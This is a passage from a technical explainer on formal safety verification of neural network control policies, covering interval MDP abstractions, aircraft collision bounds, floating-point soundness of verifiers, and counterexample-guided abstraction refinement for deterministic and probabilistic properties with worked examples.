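The first step of the published proof has a gap because it uses the upper limit of every interval at once, and these limits need not form a probability distribution. In N they are 0.38 and 0.88, which add up to 1.26. Using the real action probabilities instead fixes the step, so the theorem still holds.

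### Where to split a cell

Wide intervals give useless bounds, so the tool splits a cell into pieces until no action's probability varies by more than a threshold φ within a piece. Each piece becomes a separate choice in the interval MDP, because the real state lies in one of the pieces and the model doesn't record which.

To place a cut, the tool samples 1,000 states in the cell and runs the network on them. If the sampled probabilities already differ by more than φ, it splits without solving any mixed-integer program. For each direction of the template, it sorts the samples along that direction and looks for the cut with the lowest cross-entropy:

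H = −(1/m) × the sum, over all m samples, of [Y × log p + (1 − Y) × log(1 − p)].

Here p is the probability of the action at the sample, and Y is 1 on one side of the cut and 0 on the other. H is low when the action is likely where Y is 1 and unlikely where Y is 0. For four samples in a row with p = 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, a cut in the middle gives H ≈ 0.16 and a cut after the first or third gives about 0.51, so the tool cuts in the middle.

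The samples affect only where the cuts go. Before the tool accepts a piece, it computes bounds on the action probabilities by mixed-integer programming, so a badly placed cut wastes time but doesn't make the result unsound.

### Bounds, horizons and running times

Bacci and Parker tested networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons on three control tasks: keeping a ball bouncing with a paddle, keeping a car from hitting the car in front, and keeping a pendulum upright with a motor. In some runs, when a new cell lay inside an existing one, the tool reused the existing cell. This keeps the model small but makes the bound looser.

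| Task | Steps | Cell shape | φ | Reuses cells | Bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, few start states | 20 | rectangle | 0.1 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Ball, many start states | 20 | rectangle | 0.1 | yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball, many start states | 20 | rectangle | 0.1 | no | 0.006 | 91 |
| Ball, many start states | 20 | octagon | 0.1 | yes | 0 | 33 |
| Car | 7 | rectangle | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 | 29 |
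| Car | 7 | octagon | 0.33 | no | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | rectangle | 0.5 | yes | 0.057 | 71 |

All three rows for the ball with many start states use the same policy. The bound of 0.63 came entirely from using rectangles, since an analysis with octagons proved that this policy never fails within 20 steps. The car's bound of 0.031 may be just as loose, but nobody can tell from the bound alone.

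The horizons are short because the number of cells grows with every step. Most are the longest the tool could handle in three hours, and most of that time went into building the model rather than solving it.

Bacci and Parker's earlier version (2020) dealt with deterministic policies whose actions sometimes fail to take effect. The probability of a fault doesn't depend on the network, so an ordinary MDP was enough. That version used only rectangles and a simpler way of splitting them.

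### Adding a random environment: aircraft

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, by Katz and colleagues, puts the randomness in the environment. Its networks have five hidden layers of 25 neurons each and advise a pilot to climb, descend or hold back. The pilot responds with a delay and, 20% of the time, accelerates the wrong way. A network verifier finds which advisories are possible in each cell of the state space.

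If the network gives different advisories at the corners of a cell, the tool splits the cell without calling the verifier. This concentrates small cells along the network's decision boundaries. Splitting took 11 minutes, compared with an estimated four and a half hours for a uniform grid of the smallest cells.

Even with good cells for the network, the bound on collision probability was 1.0, the maximum possible, in a simplified test where the other aircraft always descended at 90 feet per second. The transitions caused this, because the states that can follow a cell usually overlap several other cells, and a sound model has to assign all of the probability to the most dangerous one. When Katz and colleagues also split cells whose possible successors differed a lot in risk, the bound fell to 0.0305 and the number of cells rose from 340,000 to 8.9 million. Further splits, at cells where the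 choice of advisory mattered most, lowered the bound only to 0.0268 and took four times as long.

For the full problem, the bound was 0.0605 for the worst starting position 40 seconds before the aircraft come close horizontally, and computing it took about ten days on nine processor cores. For level flight, the bound was 0.0473. Simulations gave somewhat lower probabilities with a similar pattern, so the bound is probably not very loose. The analysis also exposed an error in how the team had generated the networks, one they say would have been easy to overlook.

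### What the guarantees assume

All three methods depend on the environment model. The aircraft bound would change if pilots were assumed to move the wrong way more or less often. Bacci and Parker's environments respond deterministically, so their bounds cover only the risk from the policy's own random choices. According to the technical report by Vinzent and colleagues, the racetrack model tests for a crash only where each move ends, so a car that jumps across a wall in one move counts as safe.

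A policy can also pass verification by getting stuck. If the network picks an action that the environment doesn't allow, Vinzent and colleagues treat the run as finished, so it can't go on to reach an unsafe state. Ruling this out requires a separate check, which they leave to future work.

Their method needs integer variables with known limits, but it covers runs of any length. The interval method accepts real-valued states, but the car's bound of 0.031 covers only the first seven steps. If one could prove that every run that hasn't failed is back among the start states after seven steps, the risk over n such rounds would be at most n × 0.031, but Bacci and Parker don't prove this. The aircraft bound is for "eventually" colliding, but an encounter in that model lasts only 40 seconds.

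### Does the proof hold for the network that actually runs?

These proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but a deployed network computes in floating point, keeping a fixed number of digits and rounding after every operation. The order of operations therefore affects the result. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding, while adding the two small numbers first gives 101. Processors and software libraries add in different orders, so the same weights can produce different outputs on different machines.

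Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that neglecting floating-point rounding can invalidate a proof. Given a trained network and a verifier that neglected rounding, they searched efficiently for inputs on which the network violated the supposedly proved property.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, tampered with the weights of a digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on the machine running it. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one numerical precision and 0.11% at another. All eight verifiers they tested missed this tampering, including those designed to account for rounding in their own calculations. Those verifiers correctly bound the network as computed in exact arithmetic, but Szász and colleagues prove that such bounds may not hold for the deployed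 network. They also repeated an older attack that exploits rounding in a verifier's mixed-integer solver, and it misled three of the eight. Bacci and Parker also get their action probabilities from a mixed-integer solver.

Rounding errors are a much smaller concern for a team checking a policy it trained itself than for one checking a network from an untrusted source. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined certificates that no image within a given distance of a test image changes the classifier's answer. For three normally trained classifiers, he found false certificates only at distances of about two millionths or less, and none at the distances people actually use, between 0.141 and 0.3. After he altered the weights to amplify rounding errors, his search refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates for one classifier and 7.9% of those for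 another, although accuracy hardly changed.

To account for rounding, Murray computes how far it can move the network's outputs over all inputs near the certified one, and requires that much extra margin. His certifier takes milliseconds per input. It handles single classifications, but the same idea would work for a policy. If rounding moves each score by at most d, the running network can pick an action only if that action's exact score is within 2d of the highest. Vinzent and colleagues could therefore replace "this score exceeds every other" in their query with "this score is at least every other minus 2d". The model would gain a few transitions near decision boundaries and would be sound for the deployed network.

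The change would also cover exact ties. In the published query, a state where two actions tie for the top score satisfies the condition for neither action, although the running network picks one of them. For an interval MDP, slightly wider intervals would be enough to account for rounding, since it only shifts the action probabilities.

Another option is to verify the program that runs the network, including its floating-point operations, but this is still difficult. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested the program verifiers CBMC and ESBMC. CBMC gave correct verdicts in at most 375 of 912 runs, with 69 false alarms in the same configuration. ESBMC made no mistakes in one configuration but reached a verdict in only 162 runs. The state-by-state method of the previous section avoids the problem if the operator uses the same software and hardware, because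 it records what the running network does.

### How large a system can current tools handle?

The best recent evidence comes from non-probabilistic tools that compute every state a controlled system can reach. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four of these tools on 12 benchmarks. The networks have at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Verifiers can analyse some larger networks on their own. The tools solve essentially the same problems as in 2025, although one has become considerably faster.

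Within these limits the tools can be very quick. On a car-following task with a decision every 0.1 seconds, three tools took between 0.5 and 3.2 seconds to prove that five seconds of driving, or 50 decisions, were safe. Bacci and Parker's analysis of their car took two and a half hours to cover seven decisions. The tasks are not equivalent, because the competition's controller doesn't randomise and its car starts within a speed range of 0.2 metres per second, compared with 6 for Bacci and Parker's.

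The advantage quickly disappears with harder dynamics or more start states. For a drone with 12 state variables, one tool took 33 seconds, while another, which split the start region into 1,024 parts, took almost an hour. A third succeeded only with a start region one hundredth as wide in each direction. No tool solved a spacecraft-docking task, even though simulations suggest that the controller is safe. For methods based on cells, Katz and colleagues also note that the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, which rules out policies that act on camera images.

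Training can make a network much faster to verify. Sasaki and colleagues report verification times for two networks of the same size that control a robot driving around an obstacle. The same tool took 412 seconds to verify the network trained in the ordinary way and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained to tolerate uncertainty about the state.

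## When is a counterexample spurious, and how does refinement remove it?

In their 2022 experiments, Vinzent and colleagues picked the predicates by hand, and a poor choice produces either a model with many false alarms or one too large to compute. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) finds predicates automatically. It starts with a very coarse model and uses each false alarm to identify states that the model must keep separate.

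This section covers yes/no safety, which is whether the policy can ever reach an unsafe state. A counterexample is a single path through the finite model from a start state to an unsafe one, and it is spurious if the real system can't produce it. (For counterexamples made of many paths, see "How does refinement work when the property is a probability?".) Our robot may fall whatever it does, so its counterexample is real and there is nothing to refine, and we need a different example here.

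### The basic loop

Clarke and colleagues developed CEGAR for hardware designs, with no neural network involved. It works as follows:

1. Build a coarse over-approximation of the system.
2. Run the model checker on it. If it finds no unsafe path, the system is safe.
3. If it finds one, test whether the real system can follow that path. If so, report the violation.
4. Otherwise, split an abstract state so that the path disappears, and return to step 2.

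The test in step 3 follows a set of concrete states along the path. The set initially contains the start states in the path's first abstract state. For each move along the path, the test computes every state the system can reach in one move from the current set and keeps only those in the path's next abstract state. The path is real exactly when the set never becomes empty.

Clarke and colleagues give an example with 12 states, grouped in order into four abstract states of three each. The model checker returns a path through all four abstract states. The set of original states the system can be in along this path starts as {1, 2, 3}, becomes {4, 5, 6} and then {9}, and then is empty, because 9 has no transition to 10, 11 or 12. The abstract model contains that last step only because state 7, which the system never reaches, has such a transition. Putting 7 and 9 into different abstract states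 removes the path.

State 8 is neither reachable nor able to continue the path, so it can be grouped with 7 or with 9. With many such states and several variables, the choice affects how many abstract states the split creates. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the split with the fewest abstract states is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it. They instead use a fast rule that groups states like 8 with states like 7 and may create more abstract states than necessary.

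The rule worked well enough on a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 latches (one-bit memory elements). Two versions of an established model checker had failed on this design, but CEGAR found a subtle error in it after three refinements.

### Two ways for a policy's counterexample to fail

In *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) adapted the loop to neural policies. Their tool starts with no predicates, so the first model has a single abstract state. It computes transitions as described in "How is a sound abstraction computed from the network's weights?". For each transition, the solver supplies a witness, which is a concrete state in which the environment allows the action, the policy picks it, and it leads to the next abstract state.

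A run that arrives in the same abstract state may be in a different concrete state, and the path can then be spurious for either of two reasons. In what we can call transition-caused spuriousness, no run can take the path's actions in order and end in an unsafe state, whatever the policy does. In policy-caused spuriousness, the environment permits such a run, but the policy would choose a different action somewhere along it. This second kind doesn't occur in ordinary predicate abstraction.

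The tool first checks the environment alone, which takes little compute. If a suitable run exists, the tool runs the network on each state of the run that the solver found. If the network picks the path's action every time, this run proves that the policy is unsafe. In principle, standard methods could handle both cases if "the policy picks this action" were one more condition in the environment model. The tool checks the policy separately because every predicate derived from that condition would contain a copy of the network, and the solver's queries would soon become infeasible.

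### An example with two variables

This example reuses the tiny network from the previous section, with integers x and y from 0 to 5. "Subtract" lowers x by 1 and requires x ≥ y, while "wait" changes nothing. The network subtracts exactly when x > y. The run starts at (x, y) = (2, 1), and every state with x = 0 is unsafe.

This policy is safe, because it subtracts once, reaches (1, 1) and waits there forever. The loop takes four rounds to prove it.

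The first round has no predicates, so the only abstract state contains both the start state and the unsafe states. The tool adds the unsafe condition, x ≤ 0, as a predicate.

In round two the model has the abstract states x ≥ 1 and x = 0. "Subtract" leads from the first to the second, with (1, 0) as the witness, so subtracting once is an unsafe path in the model. But subtracting once from (2, 1) gives x = 1, so no run reaches an unsafe state this way. The counterexample is spurious because of the abstract transition.

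To repair the model, the tool computes a weakest precondition, the condition that must hold before an action for a given condition to hold after it. The tool finds it by substitution. The action replaces x with x − 1, so x ≤ 0 holds afterwards exactly when x − 1 ≤ 0, or x ≤ 1, holds before. The tool adds x ≤ 1 as a predicate. The start state now belongs to the abstract state x ≥ 2, and no single subtraction leads from there to x = 0. For a longer path, the tool repeats the substitution backwards, action by action, and adds the resulting condition at each step.

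In round three, the unsafe path subtracts twice, going from x ≥ 2 to x = 1 and then to x = 0. The environment permits the run (2, 1), (1, 1), (0, 1). The counterexample is spurious because of the policy: in (1, 1), "subtract" scores 0 and "wait" scores 0.5, so the network waits.

The tool now uses witness splitting. It compares the state the run reached, (1, 1), with the witness for the failed step, again (1, 0). For each variable that differs, it adds a bound that separates the two values. Only y differs here, so the new predicate is y ≥ 1. The tool also carries new bounds back to the start of the path by substitution, but "subtract" doesn't change y, so this adds no further predicates.

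In round four, the start state lies in the abstract state with x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 1. Subtracting can lead to x = 1 with y ≥ 1, where the network would subtract again only if 1 > y. This condition is impossible, so the model has no path to x = 0 and the policy is safe.

The network switches from one action to the other along the diagonal of the grid. The predicate y ≥ 1 matches this decision boundary only at x = 1, which is the only place this proof requires a match. In general, witness splitting approximates the boundary piece by piece, using bounds on single variables.

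Vinzent and colleagues also tried a cruder method, concretization exclusion, which separates the reached state from every other state. It would have added three predicates in round three (x ≥ 3, y ≤ 0 and y ≥ 2) instead of one.

### Why the loop ends, and why it may take too long

Every refinement separates at least two concrete states that used to share an abstract state, so N concrete states allow at most N − 1 refinements. Our example has 36 states, so the loop could have made at most 35 refinements, and it made three. With real-valued variables, the loop could go on splitting forever.

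The same argument justifies a shortcut in the tool's policy check. Many runs may fit the same sequence of actions, for instance from different start states, but the tool tests only one of them. The policy might still follow the path on another run. Ruling that out would require one large query with a copy of the network for every step. Instead, the tool refines the model, which excludes at least the run it tested, and it can find the others in later rounds. Vinzent and colleagues prove that the loop still eventually reaches a correct verdict, but it can take many rounds. For one policy that drives a truck, 20 of the 22 rounds dealt with policy-caused spuriousness, and the unsafe run that the tool finally found was one step long.

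The limit of N − 1 refinements doesn't help estimate the running time. In *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues (2026) put the number of states in a four-block problem at 100 million or more, but the 2023 tool needed only 9 to 11 rounds for its four-block policies. The work within each round takes the time because, as in the 2022 experiments, coarse models lead to hard queries about the network and fine ones can have very many abstract states. With eight blocks and 64 neurons per layer, the tool got no further than five rounds in 12 hours.

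Vinzent and colleagues reduce this work by stopping each round as soon as they find an unsafe path. To find one quickly, their tool first explores the abstract states that disagree with the unsafe condition on the fewest predicates. It computes the whole reachable model only in the final round, and only if the policy is safe. Without this guided search, the tool failed on 7 of the 20 policies it could otherwise decide. The tool also reuses results from earlier rounds, since a transition missing from a coarse model must be missing from every finer one. This helped less than the guided search.

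### Which policies the loop could decide

The 2023 experiments used 27 policies on the blocks, sliding-tile puzzle ("8-puzzle") and truck problems from 2022. Each network had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Moving a block or tile can fail, which raises the cost of moving it, and the "cost-aware" policies take these costs into account. Each run had a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

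| Problem | 16 neurons per layer | 32 neurons per layer | 64 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | safe, 9 s | safe, 13 s | safe, 82 s |
| 6 blocks | safe, 4 min | safe, 5 min | safe, 99 min |
| 8 blocks | safe, 8.1 h | no verdict | no verdict |
| 8-puzzle | unsafe, 5 min | safe, 11.1 h | safe, 11.7 h |
| 4 blocks, cost-aware | safe, 6 min | safe, 10 min | safe, 7.0 h |
| 6 blocks, cost-aware | safe, 40 min | safe, 22 min | no verdict |
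| 8 blocks, cost-aware | unsafe, 3 min | no verdict | no verdict |
| 8-puzzle, cost-aware | unsafe, 2.2 h | no verdict | no verdict |
| Truck | unsafe, 1 s | unsafe, 64 s | unsafe, 1 s |

The tool proved 14 policies safe and 6 unsafe. It decided all nine of the smallest networks but only five of the nine largest. With concretization exclusion in place of witness splitting, it decided 17 policies instead of 20 but was often faster on the easy ones.

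For comparison, Vinzent and colleagues encoded the same policies for nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, and ran six of its methods. One was bounded model checking, the step-by-step unrolling mentioned in the previous section, which can't prove safety by itself. The other five can, but none of them proved any of the policies safe.

nuXmv did better at finding violations. Bounded model checking found five of the six unsafe policies, and a variant of it found all six. On the unsafe block and puzzle policies, at least one nuXmv method was faster than CEGAR, in one case taking 8 seconds instead of 169. On the truck policies CEGAR was far ahead, with 64 seconds against 1,500 for the middle-sized network. None of the unsafe runs has more than four steps, which suits bounded model checking, because its queries grow with the length of the run.

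An earlier version of the work, *Neural Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2022), gave bounded model checking a way to prove safety. If every run longer than some length must revisit a state, the search can stop at that length. The solver did not reach that length for any of the 27 policies, so this method proved none of them safe either.

### Would better predicates help?

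Witness splitting adds a bound for every variable in which the two states differ, even if the network's decision doesn't depend on it. Suppose that in our example the witness were (4, 1), where the network subtracts, and the run had reached (2, 2), where it waits. Witness splitting would add bounds on both x and y. But changing x alone from 4 to 2 doesn't change the decision, since 2 is still greater than 1, so a bound on y might be enough.

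*Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023) automates this reasoning. Its method moves variables from their values in the witness towards their values in the reached state, and uses a solver to check whether the network's decision could change. If it can't, the variable is irrelevant and gets no bound. The method also searches for the smallest movement at which some variable becomes relevant, which roughly estimates the distance to the decision boundary. The result depends on the order in which the method tests the variables. In the example, it bounds whichever of x and y it tests second.

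One experiment compared seven methods of choosing variables and split points on 18 policies, with ten randomised runs of each. For 16 of the policies, at least one method could decide whether the policy was safe. Methods based on relevant variables were fastest on 7 of these, methods that used all the variables on 5, a simple measure of the network's sensitivity to each variable on 3, and random choice on 1. On 9 of the 16, the average times of all seven methods were of the same order of magnitude, and the times of individual runs varied widely.

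The selection reduced the number of predicates added for policy-caused spuriousness, as intended. For one six-block policy, that number fell from 30 to 17. But the loop then needed 31 rounds instead of 20 and added more predicates for transition-caused spuriousness, so the total fell only from 48 to 45. Vinzent and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks are too small for the choice of predicates to matter much. So far, their results give no reason to prefer the more elaborate method.

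### Safe because it is stuck

Some of the "safe" verdicts in the table are weaker than they seem, because the tool treats a run as finished when the network picks an action that the environment doesn't allow. In *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024) instead made the policy choose the highest-scoring allowed action. With this rule, the two 8-puzzle policies that the 2023 experiments had proved safe are both unsafe. The earlier proofs are correct, but they cover only policies that stop as soon as they attempt a disallowed action.

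The rule also makes the solver's queries harder, because whether the policy picks an action now depends on which other actions are available. For the smallest six-block network, the time rose from 98 seconds to more than six hours.

### Larger problems

Putrich and colleagues ran the loop on 26 neural policies, with 24 hours and 16 GB of memory for each. Many of the problems were much larger than those of 2023, some with more than 10⁴⁴ states. The loop reached a verdict on only five policies. For 18 of the other 21, sampling runs of the policy found an unsafe one. It therefore makes sense to simulate a policy extensively first, and to use CEGAR only if simulation finds no unsafe run.

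Putrich and colleagues also trained formula networks, which are easier to analyse, to imitate the original policies. In a formula network, each hidden neuron computes a logical AND or OR of true-or-false inputs. The loop decided 12 or 16 of the 26, depending on the training method. It proved one imitation safe in 43 seconds, compared with 22,528 seconds for the original. Only four of the 16 verdicts were "safe", and some of the imitations reached their goals much less often than the originals did. A proof about an imitation doesn't apply to the original network, so an operator who wants the guarantee has to deploy the imitation.

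## How does refinement work when the property is a probability?

The loop in the previous section doesn't help with the robot, because it checks only whether the robot can ever fall, and it can. A more useful requirement limits the probability that it falls. Suppose the limit is 0.1. The trained policy meets it, with an unsafety probability of 0.048, but the model that merges n1 and n2 into N gives 0.3. This is a false alarm that refinement should be able to remove.

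### Why one path is not enough

If the limit were 0.04, the policy would actually violate it. The robot falls in n2 with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 and in n1 with probability 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. Neither path alone exceeds 0.04, so the counterexample is the pair of paths, which has a total probability of 0.048.

In a merged model there is a further complication, because the model leaves some choices open. In N the robot may go slow or fast, and paths that make different choices there cannot simply be added up. Entering N by the likelier route and going fast has a fall probability of 0.27, and entering it by the same route and going slow has one of 0.018. Adding them would count the same 90% of runs twice. Before adding anything, we have to fix what happens in each abstract state. A rule that does this is called an adversary, because the analysis assumes it makes the worst possible choices.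 (Forejt and colleagues use the word for any policy of an MDP. Here the neural network is the policy, and the adversary makes only the choices that are still open once the network and the abstraction are fixed.)

A probabilistic counterexample consists of an adversary and a start state for which the probability of an unsafe path exceeds the limit. Fixing both makes the finite model a Markov chain, so we can list its unsafe paths and add up their probabilities. If the total exceeds the limit, some finite set of these paths has a combined probability that also exceeds it.

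### The first probabilistic loops

*Probabilistic CEGAR* (Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang, 2008) introduced the first such loop for predicate abstraction. It handled probabilistic programs, such as models of network protocols, and involved no neural networks. The tool gets an adversary and a start state from the abstract model, then collects unsafe paths, starting with the most probable. It tests each path against the real program, as ordinary CEGAR does.

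Even if every path in the collection is possible, they may not all be possible from the same real start state, because an abstract start state can contain many real ones. Suppose a different robot may start in lane 2 or lane 5 and never changes lanes. Halfway across it meets either a gust or a wet patch, each with probability 0.5. In lane 2 only the gust can knock it down, and in lane 5 only the wet patch can, in both cases with probability 0.16. The true unsafety probability is 0.08 from either lane. A model that merges the lanes can combine the fall from the gust in lane 2 with the fall from the wet patch in lane 5, which gives 0.16, even though both falls are never possible from the same lane.

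Hermanns and colleagues find the largest total probability of paths that are all possible from a single start state. For each path, they compute the condition that a start state must satisfy for the path to be possible. They weight each condition by the probability of its path, then use a MaxSMT solver to look for a start state that maximizes the total weight of the conditions it satisfies. In the lane example, that total is 0.08.

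Write R for this answer, U for the probability of the adversary's unsafe paths that are not yet in the collection, and p for the limit. There are three cases:

- If R > p, the counterexample is real.
- If R + U ≤ p, it is spurious, since even the remaining paths could not push the total above the limit.
- Otherwise, the tool doesn't know yet and has to collect more paths, which makes U smaller.

In a toy program from the paper, one refinement is enough. The limit on the unsafe probability is 0.3, and the first abstract model gives a probability of 1. Its most likely unsafe path has probability 0.81 but requires a counter to go from 0 to a bound greater than 2 in two steps of 1. This is impossible, so R is 0, U is 0.19, and the counterexample is spurious. The tool adds one predicate about the counter and proves the property on the next model.

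Hermanns and colleagues compared their refinement tool with PRISM, which builds the full model. On the hardest setting of a wireless network protocol that PRISM could finish, PRISM took 2,024 seconds and the refinement tool took 306. On a larger setting, PRISM exceeded two hours, while the refinement tool took 311 seconds. The refinement tool also handled some models with infinitely many states. But on a file-transfer protocol, PRISM took 26 seconds and the refinement tool took 91, because most details mattered to the property, which left little to abstract away, and every round of refinement took time.

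Collecting paths can require thousands of them, even for a small chain. In the three-state chain from the first section, the system crashes with probability 0.3 in each round and otherwise tries again. Each number of rounds before the crash is a separate path, and the first k paths have a total probability of 1 − 0.7ᵏ. Showing that the crash probability exceeds 0.99 therefore takes 13 paths. If the risk per round were 0.001, it would take 4,603.

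Chadha and Viswanathan (2008), in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, point out this growth and also a case in which no finite set of paths is enough. If the crash probability must be strictly below 1, the chain violates the requirement, but every finite set of paths has a probability below 1. They instead use a small MDP as the counterexample, with a relation that matches its states to states of the abstract model, so a loop appears once instead of thousands of times.

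Chadha and Viswanathan use MDPs as counterexamples, rather than just Markov chains, because they cover a larger class of safety properties. Suppose a system has two possible actions. One leads to state A with probability 3/4 and to B with probability 1/4, and the other has these probabilities reversed. Consider the requirement "either A has probability below 3/4 under every adversary, or B does". A counterexample must include both actions, because no single Markov chain can give A and B a probability of 3/4 each. One adversary is enough to refute a simple limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Chadha and Viswanathan also prove that finding the smallest counterexample of their kind is NP-hard, but they give a fast algorithm for finding one from which nothing can be removed.

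### Treating the abstraction as a game

Another line of work doesn't use path collections and starts from the fact that a merged model mixes two kinds of open choice. Some belong to the original MDP, such as whether to go slow or fast. Others exist only because the merged model doesn't record whether the robot is in n1 or n2. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, in *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, proposed separating the two kinds by giving them to different players. One player picks the concrete state within the abstract state, and the other picks the action.

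Solving the game with the players cooperating or competing gives lower and upper bounds on both the minimum and the maximum probability in the original MDP. For the robot without a trained policy, the true minimum is 0.02 and the true maximum is 0.3. A merged model that mixes the two kinds of choice shows only that both values lie between 0.02 and 0.3. The game gives both values exactly because n1 and n2 offer the same actions with the same risks, so the first player's choice between them does not affect the result.

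Once the policy is fixed, the second player has no choices left, and the first can pick n1, where the policy goes slow, or n2, where it goes fast. The bounds on the probability are now 0.02 and 0.3, and the true value is 0.048. The limit of 0.1 lies between the bounds, so this model cannot show whether the policy meets the limit, and N has to be split.

Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2010), in *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, turned game-based abstraction into a refinement loop guided by the gap between the lower and upper bounds. For a protocol that assigns network addresses, the abstraction reduced 838,905 states to 881. The true maximum expected completion time was 8.2252, and the game gave bounds of 8.1231 and 8.3047. According to *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020), Storm contains a loop of this type that builds the game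 directly from the model's description, without listing the original states.

### Adding the neural policy

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) combines the 2008 path collection with the loop for neural policies from the previous section. The outcomes of an action can now have probabilities. Some outcomes can also be left without probabilities, and the adversary then chooses the worst of them. The policy is deterministic, the variables are bounded integers, and runs have no time limit.

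The abstract model is built as before, except that each transition leads to a probability distribution over abstract states. This adds little computing time because most actions have only a few possible outcomes. The model is sound in the sense of the first section, meaning that if its worst-case unsafety probability is at most the limit, the policy's unsafety probability is also at most the limit from every permitted start state.

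If the worst case exceeds the limit, the tool analyses the counterexample in this order:

1. Take the likeliest unsafe path not yet in the collection, and test whether the environment permits it, ignoring the policy. If it doesn't, refine the model. If it does, add the path, and repeat until the total exceeds the limit.
2. Use MaxSMT to find the subset of these paths with the greatest total probability that the environment permits from a single start state. If that total isn't above the limit, go back for more paths, or refine the model if more paths cannot help.
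3. Test each path in the subset with the network included. If the policy would leave the path, refine the model.
4. Test whether the policy follows all the paths in the subset from one common start state. If so, report that the policy is unsafe. If not, refine the model.

The network appears only in the last two steps because queries that contain it take the most computation. Each step checks for a different reason the counterexample could be spurious.

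| | One path is impossible | The paths are possible, but not together |
|---|---|---|
| Because of the environment | No run can follow the path, whatever the policy does | No start state permits enough of the paths |
| Because of the policy | The network picks a different action somewhere on the path | The network follows each path from some start state, but not all of them from the same one |

The previous section covered the left-hand column and the repairs, which are weakest preconditions when the environment is the cause and witness splitting when the policy is. The top right entry is the lane example. The bottom right entry is a variant of that example in which the gust and the wet patch are dangerous in both lanes, but only for a robot that goes fast. The network goes fast in gusts only in lane 2, and on wet patches only in lane 5. The environment therefore permits both falls from either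 lane, but the policy exposes each robot to only one of them.

### Splitting the start states

For both entries in the right-hand column, the tool separates start states. It collects a start state for each group of paths that failed to fit together, lists the values of each variable in these states, and adds a predicate "variable ≤ value" for every value except the largest. For example, if the start states are in lanes 2, 5 and 9, it adds "lane ≤ 2" and "lane ≤ 5".

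In the lane example, this split doesn't remove the false alarm at once. The start state for lane 2 is now separate, but the abstract state for the wet patch still contains robots from both lanes, so in the model a robot from lane 2 can still fall there. But that path is now impossible by itself, so a later round of refinement can remove it in the ordinary way. Hermanns and colleagues split start states by a different method and also warn that the split may not remove the counterexample.

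### The robot, step by step

The tool starts with the unsafe condition as its only predicate, so its first model of our robot has two abstract states, "fallen" and "not fallen". In that model the robot can go fast, survive, and go fast again until it falls, which gives an unsafety probability of 1. The most likely unsafe path is a fall on the first move, with probability 0.3. No policy can produce this path, because the first move only brings the robot to the edge. Refinements that rule out such paths eventually separate the start, the edge states and the goal. We continue the example from that point, with n1 and n2 still merged into N.

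The worst adversary goes fast in N, and the model gives a 0.3 probability of falling, which is above the limit of 0.1. Two unsafe paths run from the start through N to "fallen", and the model distinguishes them by which random outcome of the first move led into N. The path using the outcome that leads to n1 has probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the path using the outcome that leads to n2 has probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03.

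The tool first collects the path with probability 0.27, which exceeds the limit alone, so it collects no others. The environment permits this path because a robot in n1 can go fast. There is only one start state, so the MaxSMT step also gives 0.27. The tool then includes the network, which selects slow in n1, so the policy makes the path spurious.

The abstract model contained this path only because the network goes fast in n2. Witness splitting adds a predicate that separates n2 from n1, which splits N into the two original states. In the new model the adversary has no choices left, so the unsafety probability is the exact value, 0.048. Since this is below 0.1, the tool reports that the policy is safe.

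With a limit of 0.04, the same split would lead to the opposite verdict. The tool would first collect the path with probability 0.03, which is below the limit, and then add the one with probability 0.018. The network follows both paths from the same start state, so their total probability of 0.048 makes the policy unsafe.

### Why an incomplete check does no harm

Step 4 can overlook a real violation. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and the collection has three paths, A and B with probability 0.06 each and C with 0.05. Without the policy, start state s permits A and C, and start state t permits B and C. Each pair totals 0.11, and the solver returns A and C. The network follows A only from s and C only from t, so the tool finds no start state from which the network follows both. But the network also follows B from t, and B and C together exceed the limit, so the policy is unsafe.

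To avoid this, the solver would have to find the best subset with the network included in the query. Vinzent and colleagues note that few solvers support such queries, and they accept the gap. The tool splits the start states and builds a new model instead of reporting a violation. Once s and t are separated, a later round can test B and C individually.

The gap can therefore delay a verdict but cannot make it wrong. The tool reports "safe" only when the worst-case probability in a sound model is within the limit. It reports "unsafe" only when it has a real start state from which the policy follows a set of paths whose total probability exceeds the limit. A failed check in step 4 leads to neither verdict.

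The analysis of a single counterexample could run forever, since loops in the model can produce infinitely many unsafe paths. The tool therefore stops collecting paths once their total probability exceeds the limit and the collection contains a path less likely than a preset minimum, which was 0.00001 in the experiments. It then refines the model even if it hasn't established that the counterexample is spurious.

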